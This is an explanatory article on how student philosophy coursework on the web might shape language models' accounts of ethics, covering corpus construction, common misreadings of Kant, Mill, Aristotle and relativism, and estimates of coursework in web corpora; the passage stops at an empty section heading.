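# How student philosophy writing on the web shapes language models' moral reasoning

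## From web pages to a model's account of ethics

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of their moral philosophy from text on the public web. Philosophers wrote some of that text, and teachers, journalists and forum users wrote more. Part of it is ethics coursework, meaning the essays, notes, homework answers and study guides that students write or that other people write for them. Some coursework gets the theories wrong. It is hard to test whether those mistakes carry over into models' answers about ethics, because a page goes through many steps before a model learns from it.

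*Student Sample Essay*, an anonymous paper on the website of California State University, Sacramento, misstates Immanuel Kant's argument against borrowing money on a promise you know you cannot keep. If everyone acted on that principle, the student writes, it "would certainly have disastrous effects", because nobody would lend, contracts would bind no one, and society would become "unbearable to live in". Kant argues in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* that the principle would "necessarily destroy itself" as a universal law, whether or not it harmed anyone. The professor gave the essay 9.5 out of 10, and none of the comments inserted in the text corrects the mistake.

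The student makes a small mistake. The verdict and most of the steps are right, and the student even notes elsewhere that Kant wants people to act "without thinking of the consequences". But at the end, the student describes a society that nobody would enjoy instead of a practice that could not exist. Kant's text contradicts that explanation, so it is a misreading rather than one side of a scholarly dispute.

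Suppose a company trains a model on a copy of this page, and a user later asks the model why Kant forbids lying. The user gets the answer that a world of liars would be an unhappy place. The answer's resemblance to the essay suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that the essay, or a thousand like it, produced the answer.

### How a page becomes training data

The process starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages, follows their links and saves copies. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. Most open collections start instead from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl had produced 100 snapshots of the web by then.

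A saved page contains layout code, menus and cookie notices as well as prose, and text extraction strips these out. To test how much extraction quality matters, Penedo and colleagues trained some small models on Common Crawl's ready-made text files and others on text they had extracted themselves with a better tool. The models trained on the better-extracted text performed better. On the Sacramento page, only an asterisk marks the professor's comments between the student's paragraphs, so an extractor would presumably keep both and merge the professor's words with the student's.

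The next step is deduplication, the removal of copies. To find exact copies, a program computes a short numerical fingerprint for each document and drops any document whose fingerprint has already appeared. Near copies, such as the same study guide with a different footer, are harder to find. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a large open collection that the company Essential AI built from Common Crawl. The method estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents, which is the number of short text sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Each document gets 14 groups of nine fingerprints, and two documents count as copies if all nine match in at least one group. A pair with similarity *s* is therefore caught with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁹)¹⁴, which is less than 3 percent at a similarity of 0.5, about 44 percent at 0.7, and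 more than 99 percent at 0.9.

Deduplication leaves repeated ideas in place when they are worded differently. Two students who explain the same misunderstanding in their own words will almost certainly share less than half their phrasing, so both essays stay.

The builders then filter out pages they don't want. Here, a language filter keeps only pages in English. A quality filter is any rule or classifier (a small model trained to sort documents into categories) that decides which pages enter the collection. The rules of Hojel and colleagues reject a page if it has fewer than 50 words, mostly repeats the same few phrases, or contains more than ten words from a list of obscenities. None of these rules tests whether a page is accurate. Many builders add an educational classifier, which scores how useful a page would be for teaching.

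What remains is a pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns. The counts from *Essential-Web* give a sense of the scale:

| Stage | Documents left (billions) | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pages from 101 Common Crawl snapshots | 248.4 | – |
| Exact copies within a snapshot | 168.7 | 32.1% |
| Exact copies across snapshots | 91.7 | 45.6% |
| Near copies within a snapshot | 70.5 | 23.1% |
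| Pages not in English | 34.8 | 50.8% |
| Pages that fail the quality rules | 23.6 | 32.1% |

The builders ran some steps in parallel and estimated the rates for single stages from a sample. They removed 224.8 billion documents, or 90.5 percent of the total. The selection was mostly not severe, because nearly four fifths of the removed documents were copies and only about one in twenty failed the quality rules. An ordinary English essay that exists in one version faces only the quality rules, and two thirds of the documents that reach them pass.

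Builders differ in how much they select after this point. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a model from the crawl to the finished assistant and release the data for every stage. They cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion with rules and a language filter, then to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. They then scored the pages for quality within each topic, dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. In one example, they drop the bottom 40 percent and include the top 5 percent seven times. A scheme like this can drop a student essay or, if it scores well, count it several times.

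The next step is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the corpus token by token. A token is usually a word or part of one, and *Essential-Web* contains 24 trillion of them. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the actual next token more probable. Apart from clues on the page, the model gets no indication that a sentence is false, or that a sophomore wrote it rather than Kant.

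The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, ratings or written principles. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added a stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training, much of it questions and answers that other models had written. In post-training, they first trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing good answers. So by the time a user asks about Kant, the model has also learned from a good deal of text that wasn't written by students or philosophers.

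### Four links between an essay and an answer

For coursework to cause the model's mistake, four conditions must hold, and each needs a different kind of evidence. There must be a lot of coursework, it must repeat the same errors, it must survive filtering, and the model must learn those errors and keep them through post-training.

A researcher can estimate how much of an open corpus's writing on ethics is student work by drawing a random sample of those pages and having readers or a classifier pick out the coursework. The most relevant figure is coursework's share of the text about a particular theory. A few thousand tokens on the lying promise are a negligible part of a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, but the relevant comparison is with other text on Kant and lying. The *Essential-Web* corpus makes such a count easier because a small model has labeled every document by subject, page type,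 educational level and technical correctness. Student work is not among the page types, however, so researchers would still have to identify it.

To find out whether many writers make the same systematic error or their mistakes vary, people who know the theories have to read the essays and mark the errors. For Kant, anecdotes suggest a systematic error. In the blog post *first rule of kant scholarship* (2011), an ethics instructor quotes a student who keeps trying to explain Kant and says "I end up putting it in terms of consequences". The Sacramento student, from a different classroom, makes the same mistake. Two students are too few to show how common it is, and some errors may also come from teaching materials. The instructor had looked through lecture notes on the web and found that they repeatedly misinform students about how Kant's principle relates to the Golden Rule, in some cases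 by treating the two as the same. The Sacramento student also equates them, and may well have been taught to.

Published teaching material can also contain the consequence slip. LibreTexts' *Immanuel Kant*, a page from an open textbook, introduces the ban on lying by asking whether the reader would want everyone to lie, and objects that "we could never trust anything that anyone said". The page later reprints Kant's own argument. Any study of repetition therefore has to compare error rates in coursework with those in all other writing on the topic, because if teachers and textbooks make the mistake as often as students do, finding it in a model is little evidence that the model learned it from students.

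To test what survives filtering, a researcher needs pages on which people have already marked the errors, and can then compare the pages' share of the text and their error rate before and after the filter. The filter might remove bad essays, or it might remove so much other text that coursework makes up a larger share of what remains. Anyone with enough storage can make the comparison, because Ettinger and colleagues released both their pool of cleaned text and the final mix.

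Learning is the most expensive link to test, because a clean test requires training models that differ only in their data. Penedo and colleagues did this to choose their filters, training models of 1.71 billion parameters with identical settings on equal amounts of text. For each version of the corpus, they trained two models with different random samples and starting points, then compared the average scores. They trained more than 70 models, which took an estimated 80,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips. The same design, with coursework left in one corpus and removed from the other, would directly test whether coursework affects a model's account of ethics. But models this small may not give a coherent account of Kant in either case, and then finding no difference would mean little.

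It is easier to check whether an error lasts through post-training, since this takes only a base model, its finished version and a set of questions. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons for almost 30 combinations of model and training method in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They counted the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then subtracted the changes expected from guessing. For questions with *k* options, guessing is expected to change a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1) of answers from wrong to right, where *a* and *b* are the model's accuracy before and after post-training. If accuracy rises from 40 to 60 percent on four-option questions, guessing would account for 8 percentage points of the wrong-to-right changes.

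Post-training from base models mostly caused low to moderate forgetting, especially on questions about culture and general knowledge. Corrections came mainly in math and logic. Harmon and colleagues caution that a corrected answer often reflects knowledge the model already had and now uses more readily. To track misreadings, their method would also need to record which wrong answer the model gave, because a model that blames the unhappy world before post-training and makes an unrelated mistake about Kant afterward has not kept the student's error.

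There is some reason to expect that what a model learns in pretraining is hard to revise. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes experiments in which a model first learned facts about one set of individuals and then, in later training, about new ones. The model learned the new facts slowly, while its performance on the old ones dropped fast. Developers who wanted to correct a model's philosophy piece by piece might face the same trade-off. But a misreading of Kant differs from a fact about an individual, and a base model that has seen both the misreading and a better account may need only a little further training to favor the better one.

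The effect of flawed coursework depends on how these links turn out, and there are three main possibilities. Students' errors may have little effect, because they are scattered or because accurate text outweighs them. If enough students make the same mistake, the model may learn it as the standard account. Or models' errors may come from elsewhere, such as textbooks, popular summaries, post-training or weak reasoning, and would persist even if every student essay were removed from the training data.

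### Knowing, applying and judging

A model can get ethics wrong in at least three ways. It may not know a theory well enough to state it and its reasons accurately. It may fail to apply the theory when asked to work out what it implies for an unfamiliar case. Or it may judge badly, by missing what matters in a situation or failing to reach a defensible view of what to do, whether or not anyone has mentioned a theory.

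Models can do one of these and fail at another. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts, which they defined correctly 94.2 percent of the time. Each model then had to classify, generate and edit examples of the concepts it had defined correctly, and all seven had high failure rates. The models, which included GPT-4o, are from an older generation, but any test of models on ethical theories has to allow for this gap, because a model that correctly defines the categorical imperative may still be unable to apply it.

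According to *Discerning What Matters* (2025), most ethics tests give the model a scenario in which someone has already picked out the morally important facts, whereas an adviser in real life has to find them first. The paper also cites 2022 work by Albrecht and colleagues, who found that models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets made mistakes people rarely make and changed their verdicts when the wording changed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nunes and colleagues on a related problem, "moral hypocrisy", in which a model's judgments of concrete cases don't match the abstract principles it endorses.

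The Sacramento student's mistake primarily concerns a model's knowledge of ethics. A model could repeat the mistake and still give a user good advice about a loan, while another could explain Kant correctly and advise badly. The mistake may not show even when a model applies the theory, because Kant and the student agree that the man must not make the promise. A test that scores only verdicts would mark both correct. Detecting the mistake requires a question whose answer depends on which reading the model uses, such as whether Kant would allow false promises in a society whose members had stopped trusting each other's word and were happier for it. The student's objection would no longer apply, since nothing disastrous follows, but Kant's principle would still defeat itself because nobody there would accept the promise.

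## Common student misreadings of ethical theories

A grader needs a correct account of Kant to mark the Sacramento student's explanation as wrong. Graders also need correct accounts of utilitarianism and Aristotle's virtue ethics, which introductory courses often teach alongside Kant. The primary texts are clear enough to rule out many popular summaries, though not every disputed one.

### The three theories in brief

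Utilitarianism judges actions by the happiness they produce. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), holds that actions are "right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness" and wrong as they tend to produce the reverse. He defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and he thinks some kinds of pleasure are better than others. The happiness of everyone concerned counts equally, including the agent's. People need not work out the effects of every act, because they can rely on secondary rules, such as the rule against lying, which sum up what humanity has learned about the effects of actions. They have to go back to the principle itself only when these rules conflict.

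In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (the same book as the *Fundamental Principles*, in a newer translation), Kant argues that an action's moral worth depends on its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, and not on what the action achieves. The categorical imperative, a command that holds whatever a person wants, is to act only on maxims that one can at the same time will as universal laws. Some maxims fail this test because thinking of them as universal laws produces a contradiction. We can think of others, such as the maxim of never helping anyone, as universal laws but cannot will them. Kant also states the imperative as a demand to treat humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means".

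In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what makes a person good. A virtue such as courage is a settled state of character, which people acquire by practice, much as builders learn by building. It is a mean between two vices, as courage is between cowardice and rashness. The mean is relative to the person, and someone with practical wisdom finds it by reasoning. To act virtuously, a person must do the right thing, know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a firm character.

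### The lying promise, worked twice

Kant describes a man who needs money and knows he will never be able to repay a loan, but also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a fixed date. The man is considering this maxim: when I believe I am short of money, I will borrow some and promise to pay it back, although I know I never will.

If the maxim were a universal law, everyone who felt short of money would make such promises with no intention of keeping them. Nobody would believe a promise to repay, and people would laugh at it as "vain pretense". The man wills to get money through a promise that works only if the lender believes it, but he also wills a law under which no lender would, so he cannot have both. Kant concludes that the law would make both the promise and its purpose impossible. The argument does not depend on whether people would be worse off.

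The usual student version is "Kant says lying is wrong because society would fall apart if everyone lied." It starts with the same man and the same law, and it also predicts that trust would collapse. But, like the Sacramento essay, it treats the promise as wrong because the collapse would make people miserable, whereas in Kant's argument the collapse matters because it would make the man's plan unworkable. A grader therefore can't tell from a mention of lost trust which argument the student has in mind.

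Kant explicitly rejects the student's reason. A maxim fails, he writes, because it has no place in a possible system of universal law, not because of any "disadvantage impending for you or someone else". He also distinguishes whether a false promise is right from whether it is prudent. A prudent man might keep his promises because a ruined reputation would harm him more than the loan would help him. But that policy rests only on "worrisome consequences", and abandoning it can sometimes be to his advantage.

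Both arguments ordinarily forbid the lying promise, but they disagree about a society that is happier without trust. For example, easy credit might have ruined many families in a town. If everyone there made lying promises, the lenders would close, households would save instead of borrowing, and people would be better off on the whole. Anyone who looks only at the results of everyone making such promises has to allow the man to make his. Kant still forbids it, because if everyone used the man's way of getting a loan, nobody could get a loan that way.

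The case works only if the man would end up without his money. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), Christine Korsgaard defends a reading on which the contradiction is that you defeat your own purpose. If a charity replaced the lenders and gave grants to everyone in need, the man would get his money, and on her reading the contradiction might disappear.

Kant himself discusses a related case, in which a comfortable man wishes nobody any harm but refuses to help anyone. Kant concedes that humanity could survive if everyone acted this way, and would even do better than in a world where people talk about benevolence, occasionally practice it, and cheat when they can. He still condemns the maxim, because the man may one day need help and would have willed a world in which he couldn't hope for it. The concession makes little sense if Kant's test is simply whether a maxim would have bad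 results for society.

### Other misreadings of Kant

The sentence "Kant says you should never use people as a means" leaves out "merely", which makes a demanding principle impossible to follow. People use each other as means all the time, and even in Kant's ideal community of rational beings, the realm of ends, they relate to each other "as ends and means". Kant's example of a man who borrows money on a lying promise is different because the lender could not agree to what the man is doing to him. A good test question is whether a passenger who pays a willing taxi driver for a ride violates the humanity formula. The passenger does not, but without "merely" the formula would forbid the ride and almost every other purchase.

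Another common summary runs "For Kant, being moral means doing your duty, which means following the rules." If the rules are those of a state, a church or an employer, this is close to the view Kant attacks. He complains that earlier philosophers saw that duty binds people to laws but did not see that a person is subject "only to his own and yet universal legislation". If the law came from someone else, people would need some further interest, such as hope of reward or fear of punishment, to obey it. The command would then hold only for people who had that interest, so it would not be categorical. Kant calls the principle that we give ourselves the law *autonomy*. The law still has to hold for every rational being, so autonomy doesn't make morality a matter of taste.

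To test for this error, suppose a government orders its clerks to borrow money abroad on promises it does not intend to keep. Does Kant's theory give the clerks a duty to make those promises? Someone who equates duty with obedience will say yes, but on Kant's account an order cannot turn a lying promise into a duty. The question should not be about overthrowing the government, because Kant, as Korsgaard notes, insists that there is never a right to revolution.

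The Sacramento student's other mistake, which also appears in some lecture notes, is to say that the categorical imperative is "basically the Golden Rule". In a footnote, Kant considers the negative version of the rule, that you should not do to others what you don't want them to do to you. He calls it trivial and objects that it contains no duties to yourself. He adds that it gives no basis for a duty to help others, because many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from giving any, and that a criminal could use it to argue against the judge who punishes him.

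Taken literally, the Golden Rule forbids a judge to impose a just sentence that the judge would hate to serve. Kant treats this result as a reason to reject the rule as a basic principle. Students have better grounds for connecting the rule with utilitarianism than with Kant's ethics, since Mill finds in it "the complete spirit of the ethics of utility".

### Misreadings of utilitarianism

Mill spends much of the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* correcting misunderstandings of his theory. Some critics thought it recommended pursuing one's own happiness, and others thought it required a calculation before every action.

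Mill's utilitarian standard is "the greatest amount of happiness altogether", but the phrase "the greatest good for the greatest number" can make the theory sound like majority rule, as in "Utilitarianism says to do whatever most people want." The majority's choice can reduce total happiness when a small group has more at stake than a large one. Suppose ten neighbors vote on a nightly fireworks display. Nine would each gain one unit of happiness, and the tenth, who would lose sleep every night, would lose 20. The display wins the vote nine to one, but total happiness falls by 11 units, so a utilitarian should not support it. A student who thinks the theory follows the majority will conclude that a utilitarian should. The units are artificial, but the example requires only that one person's loss outweigh the combined gains of the rest.

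Two passages in Mill might lead students to confuse utilitarianism with majority rule. He quotes Jeremy Bentham's rule "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one", which sounds like a rule for elections. In context, it means that equal amounts of happiness matter equally, whoever enjoys them. Mill also says that the majority of people who know two pleasures can settle which is better. But he is explaining how to rank pleasures, and he never proposes to decide by vote which actions are right.

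"Utilitarianism says the ends justify the means" is harder to grade, because it is partly true. Mill holds that only effects on happiness can ultimately justify an action, and he writes that it may be a duty to steal food or medicine to save a life, or even to kidnap the only qualified doctor. The slogan becomes a misreading when a student takes it to mean that a good goal excuses whatever someone does to reach it. The harm done along the way and the damage to useful rules also count. A lie may serve an immediate purpose, but it also weakens the trust on which much of human happiness depends. Mill calls such shortsighted expediency "a branch of the hurtful". He allows exceptions to the rule against lying, such as lying to keep information from a criminal, but wants people to recognize them openly and define their limits.

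A question about a charity can distinguish the slogan from the theory. Suppose a fundraiser tells donors a lie that will bring in $1,000 for a hospital but will predictably cost it $5,000 in later gifts. Does the good cause make the lie right? The crude version of the slogan implies that it does, while Mill's account implies that it does not unless the lie has some other benefit large enough to make up for the loss.

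### Moderation and tolerance

Students often summarize Aristotle's doctrine of the mean as "moderation in everything", but he thinks the right amount depends on the person and the situation. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds is too little, a trainer will not automatically prescribe six. Six pounds may be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. Similarly, a virtuous person has feelings "at the right times, with reference to the right objects", toward the right people and for the right reasons, so the right amount of a feeling may be large. Aristotle also says that virtue, though a mean between two vices, is an extreme "with regard to what is best and right".

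Aristotle writes that some actions, such as adultery, theft and murder, have no mean. They are always wrong, and it makes no sense to look for the right time or way to commit them. Asking how much a virtuous person would steal therefore exposes the misreading. Moderation in everything implies a moderate amount, but Aristotle's answer is nothing. Questions about anger are a weaker test, because a student who recommends moderate anger can cite Aristotle, who writes at one point that we stand well with regard to anger "if we feel it moderately".

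Students also confuse moral relativism with tolerance, though relativism has no single founding text for them to misread. Relativism is the view that the truth of moral judgments depends on the beliefs of a person or a group. From this, students conclude that "morality is relative, so nobody should judge other cultures." But that conclusion is itself a moral rule meant to apply to everyone. A relativist can hold that tolerance is right by one society's standards, but must accept that intolerance is right by the standards of any society whose beliefs support it. To argue for a general duty of tolerance, the student needs another premise, such as that it is wrong to impose rules on people that you cannot justify to them. A relativist then has to explain why that premise isn't relative too.

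Suppose a society believes that it ought to persecute a religious minority. A relativism based on each society's beliefs implies that the persecution is not wrong for that society, but a student who confuses relativism with tolerance will say the theory implies that it is wrong.

Students who endorse relativism are not always tolerant in practice. Satris (1988), in *Studencki relatywizm*, the Polish reprint of a 1986 article from the journal *Teaching Philosophy*, describes an introductory course in which many students wrote that everyone has their own values. When the class discussed sexuality, the students who had stressed doing what feels right to you were among the least tolerant of unconventional relationships. Satris concludes that these students were protecting their own opinions from criticism rather than holding a philosophical position, and that they did not necessarily extend the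 same protection to other people's opinions.

### Misreading or interpretation?

Some apparent student errors resemble views that philosophers have defended. The Sacramento student, for example, sounds a lot like Mill. Mill writes that Kant "fails, almost grotesquely" to find a contradiction in the universal adoption of immoral rules, and shows only that nobody would choose the consequences. Later in the book, he argues that all rational beings could adopt even a rule of utter selfishness. Mill thinks Kant's principle has a meaning only if it tells us to follow rules that would benefit people's collective interest if everyone adopted them.

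But Mill is objecting to Kant. He knows that Kant claims to find a contradiction, and he argues that the claim fails. A student who explains this and sides with Mill has understood Kant well. Students misread Kant when they present the bad consequences as his own reason.

Korsgaard also argues against treating Mill's version as an interpretation of Kant on the grounds that it gives the word "contradiction" no meaning. One could supply a meaning by defining a rational being as someone who opposes bad consequences, so that willing them would contradict a rational will. But this definition would assume what Kant is trying to prove, that reason commits us to morality.

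Philosophers do disagree about what the contradiction is. Korsgaard distinguishes three readings, each of which gives a different account of the lying promise:

| Reading | What goes wrong when everyone makes lying promises | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The man would be making a kind of promise that no longer exists | Universal killing would not make killing impossible |
| Teleological | Promising would no longer serve its natural purpose of creating trust | The man may not care about that purpose |
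| Practical | A false promise would no longer get the man his money | Killing for revenge would still achieve its purpose |

The two readings give different results in cases of violence. Korsgaard imagines someone who kills babies that cry more than average at night, to get enough sleep. Promising is a practice that people would abandon if everyone broke its rules, but killing depends only on the laws of nature and remains possible however often people do it. The logical reading therefore gives no contradiction. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard prefers, some violent maxims fail. A person who murders a rival to get a job wants to keep the job, and if everyone got jobs this way, the murderer would be in danger too. Korsgaard admits that this argument doesn't cover revenge or suicide, but she thinks the humanity formula easily handles killings for revenge or out of hatred.

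Korsgaard also uses the practical reading to answer an old objection from F. H. Bradley, who pointed out that if everyone helped the poor, no poor people would be left to help, so charity would contradict itself as surely as theft does. Korsgaard replies that someone who helps the poor wants to relieve their poverty. That purpose would be achieved in a world without poverty, but the man who needs a loan could not get one in a world without trust.

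In *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, Stapleford (2007) disputes Korsgaard's conclusion, arguing that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text and that she rejects the teleological reading because she misunderstands the role of natural purposes in Kant's argument. *About the Groundwork*, a university study guide, explains the practical reading to students, on which the lying promiser thwarts his own end of getting the money.

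A fair grader should therefore accept several answers. A student who writes that the man wouldn't get his loan is giving the practical reading. One who writes that lying promises would destroy the trust that promises exist to create is close to the teleological reading. Neither has to mention a logical impossibility. The error is to give general unhappiness as the reason why the lying promise is wrong. Questions about promises are also fairer than questions about killing. All three readings condemn the lying promise, but a student who finds no contradiction in a universal law of revenge may be right.

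Other philosophers have tried to connect Kant with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their outcomes. R. M. Hare argued that Kant's principles are compatible with a form of utilitarianism, whatever Kant himself believed. David Cummiskey argues that if rational beings have the special value Kant gives them, we have reason to promote that value, even when doing so leaves some people worse off. Parfit (2006), in *Kant's arguments for his formula of universal law*, criticizes Kant's assumption that a command which applies to people regardless of their desires can only restrict the form of their maxims. Parfit replies that such a command could also give everyone an end to pursue. If so, Kant has not ruled out a categorical command to promote happiness.

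Hare, Cummiskey and Parfit discuss what follows from Kant's premises, or what he failed to rule out. None of their arguments shows that Kant's own reason against the lying promise is that general unhappiness would result. A student can use these arguments to claim that Kant should have been a consequentialist, but they can't replace an account of what he wrote.

Read as charitably, only some of the other errors are misreadings. Equating duty with obedience, or utilitarianism with majority rule, is still a misreading because the texts directly contradict it. Dropping "merely" from Kant's rule against using people merely as means is an error if the student goes on to condemn ordinary cooperation, but in everyday English "using people" often already means using them merely as means. A student can fairly say that Kant's principle resembles the Golden Rule, but not that the two are the same. "The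 ends justify the means" is wrong only if the student ignores the harm the means cause. Calling Aristotle's mean "moderation" is wrong only if the student takes it to be an average amount or applies it to acts like theft. Inferring tolerance from relativism is a mistake in reasoning rather than a misreading, unless the student attributes the inference to an author who rejects it.

### How common the errors are

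The best available count is of relativism, and it comes from Satris, who asked an introductory class to write a page or two on their own conception of human excellence before reading Plato's *Meno*. He received 22 papers and quotes relativist passages from 11 of them. Most of these 11 students said excellence depends on the individual, and a few said it depends on society. One of the other papers defended a Christian ideal.

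At least half the class wrote something relativist. But this was one small class, Satris chose and classified the passages himself, and the assignment asked for each student's own view, which may have prompted students to answer that everyone has their own. He acknowledges that he may have caused the relativism as well as discovered it. He also gives no count of students who confused relativism with tolerance, only his impression of the later discussions.

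Other teachers report similar experiences. Momeyer (1995), in *Teaching Ethics to Student Relativists*, describes student relativism as an unreflective response to moral questions, unlike the relativism that philosophers defend. Pfister writes in *Classification of Strategies for Dealing with Student Relativism* that it is widespread in introductory courses and that teachers have debated how to deal with it since the 1980s. In a University of Colorado Boulder article, Talbot, a philosophy teacher, describes a student who interrupted a discussion of what the law should be to ask whether the class should be debating it at all. These accounts make it plausible that the attitude is common, but they don't give a rate.

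A survey could come closer. *Reconnecting with the Student Relativist*, a conference presentation, describes a pilot project that collected students' opinions on typical relativist slogans. But a student may agree with a slogan without understanding or believing the theory behind it, so such a survey would need follow-up questions like the one about the persecuted minority.

The evidence for the misreadings of Kant, Mill and Aristotle is anecdotal. It includes the Sacramento essay and the blog post by the instructor whose student kept explaining Kant in terms of consequences. Mill complained in 1861 that writers "in books of weight and pretension" kept mistakenly treating utility as opposed to pleasure, and that the younger generation was learning the word "utilitarian" only in this sense. His complaint is also anecdotal, and it concerns published authors rather than students.

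Students' errors may also be systematic. Satris believes that American public schools teach students to treat every nonscientific controversy as a matter of opinion, and that students learn the slogans from their teachers and each other. If he is right, students in different classrooms will make the same mistake in nearly the same words. He does not test this explanation.

Exam boards are well placed to produce better numbers because their examiners read many answers to the same question. A remark in an examiner's report that "many candidates" confused Kant's theory with the Golden Rule would be well informed but still anecdotal. A useful count would include how many answers the examiners checked, how many contained each error and how often two examiners agreed.

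## How much ethics coursework web corpora contain

No one appears to have published a count of the ethics coursework in any web corpus. Researchers have counted pages by website and labeled them by subject and format, but they have not separated students' essays on Kant from professors' articles. Any estimate therefore has to combine a few measured numbers with several assumed ones.

### How coursework gets online

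Coursework reaches the public web through at least seven channels. Nobody seems to have measured error rates by channel, so the ratings in this table are judgments based on who writes and checks the text.

| Channel | Who writes and checks it | Likelihood of errors | What may keep it out of a crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay-sharing sites | Students, usually with no check | High | Previews that hide most of the text |
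| Essay mills, which sell papers to order | Paid writers | Fairly high | Little for free samples; customers' papers stay private |
| Document-sharing sites such as Scribd and Course Hero | Students, teachers and publishers | Varies widely | Subscriptions and logins |
| Study guides such as eNotes | Paid writers and teachers | Moderate, mostly from oversimplifying | Partial paywalls |
| Question-and-answer pages | Anyone, or tutors on paid sites such as Chegg | High on open sites, lower with tutors | Subscriptions on paid sites |
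| Class blogs | Students, sometimes with a teacher's comments | High | Private settings |
| Edited undergraduate journals | Selected students and their editors | Low | Very little |

Essay mills post free samples where search engines will find them, which also makes the samples easy to crawl. Edited journals are just as easy to crawl, but they are small and publish a different kind of essay. The summer issue of The Oracle (2026), the undergraduate philosophy journal of York University in Canada, has nine essays, each with a named editor, on subjects including Michael Della Rocca's monism and whether old-growth forests deserve honor. An essay that only explains the categorical imperative would be unusual there, so journals like this probably add few errors or corrections about it to web corpora.

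A paywall keeps out only the text that a site hides from the crawler. An essay's opening paragraphs can enter a corpus without the rest if the site shows them as a preview. The Sacramento student's mistake comes at the end of the argument, so a preview might omit it, but a preview could just as easily omit the passage in which another student gets Kant right.

Site owners can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl respects these requests, but they affect only future visits. The *Essential-Web* corpus draws on 101 snapshots from 2013 to 2024, so it may contain an essay saved in 2015 from a site that has since blocked the crawler. The crawler also misses many pages that aren't blocked. One of Common Crawl's engineers told the Mozilla Foundation (2024) that the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses that exist.

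### Counts by website

In 2023, The Washington Post ranked the websites in C4, a collection of about 160 billion tokens that Google filtered from a single Common Crawl snapshot. Scribd came third, behind Google's patent site and Wikipedia. *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset* (Tietze, 2023) lists some results from the newspaper's lookup tool. The site in 11th place had 55 million tokens, or 0.04 percent of the total, so Scribd must have had at least that many.

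Scribd is a subscription library, so its rank shows that a paywall doesn't always keep text out of a corpus. Scribd also holds books, manuals and business documents, so we can't tell from its rank how much of the text came from students.

Most of C4 comes from much smaller sites. According to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, the Post's reporters first planned to categorize only the 1,000 largest sites, but found that these held just 8 percent of the tokens. The full list had 15.7 million domains, and about a third fit no category, often because the site no longer existed. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a newer sample of 200 billion tokens, where 18,500 domains had more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million had fewer.

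An essay site could therefore rank fairly high and still contribute very little. A site with 1,000 papers of 1,500 tokens each would have 1.5 million tokens. It would rank far above a discussion forum that Tietze found at rank 106,350 with 190,000 tokens, but would make up only about 0.001 percent of C4.

No published table seems to give C4 ranks or token counts for named essay sites, although the data to produce one exist. Hagar and Bandy (2025), in *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, released domain statistics for 96 Common Crawl snapshots, along with the web addresses in C4 and two other training corpora. With a list of essay sites, a researcher could look up how many pages the crawler saved from each site and how many ended up in the three corpora.

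Counts do exist for two study sites. *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset*, an online research log, covers web pages that an automated method scored as useful for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The humanities selection has 28.3 million pages, and eNotes ranks seventh among its domains:

| Site | Pages in the humanities selection | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | 288,374 | 1.02% |
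| English Wikipedia | 254,627 | 0.90% |
| eNotes | 108,256 | 0.38% |
| English Wikisource, a library of original texts | 58,026 | 0.21% |

The science selection contains 40,781 pages from the homework site Chegg. The study-guide site eNotes is more relevant here, because it alone supplied almost twice as many humanities pages as a large library of primary texts. But eNotes covers literature and history as well as philosophy, and the scoring method may have favored pages written for study.

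Study sites are less prominent in a complete crawl. A December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot has about 2.17 billion pages. Scribd, Course Hero, Studocu, Chegg and eNotes are not among the domains that Common Crawl lists with more than 94,000 pages, so each supplied less than 0.005 percent of the snapshot. Answers.com, an open question-and-answer site, had 95,571 pages.

Scribd hasn't necessarily shrunk since C4, because one ranking counts tokens and the other counts pages. If Scribd's documents average 5,000 tokens, 55 million tokens would fit into 11,000 pages. Common Crawl also warns that highly ranked sites are underrepresented because its crawler tries not to overload servers.

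Class blogs are even harder to identify in these figures. Blogspot, a free blogging service, was the largest domain in the snapshot, with 19.4 million pages on almost 244,000 blogs, but its total doesn't separate any class blogs from recipe blogs and travel diaries. The totals for university domains likewise combine student papers with course catalogs and research.

### What the category labels miss

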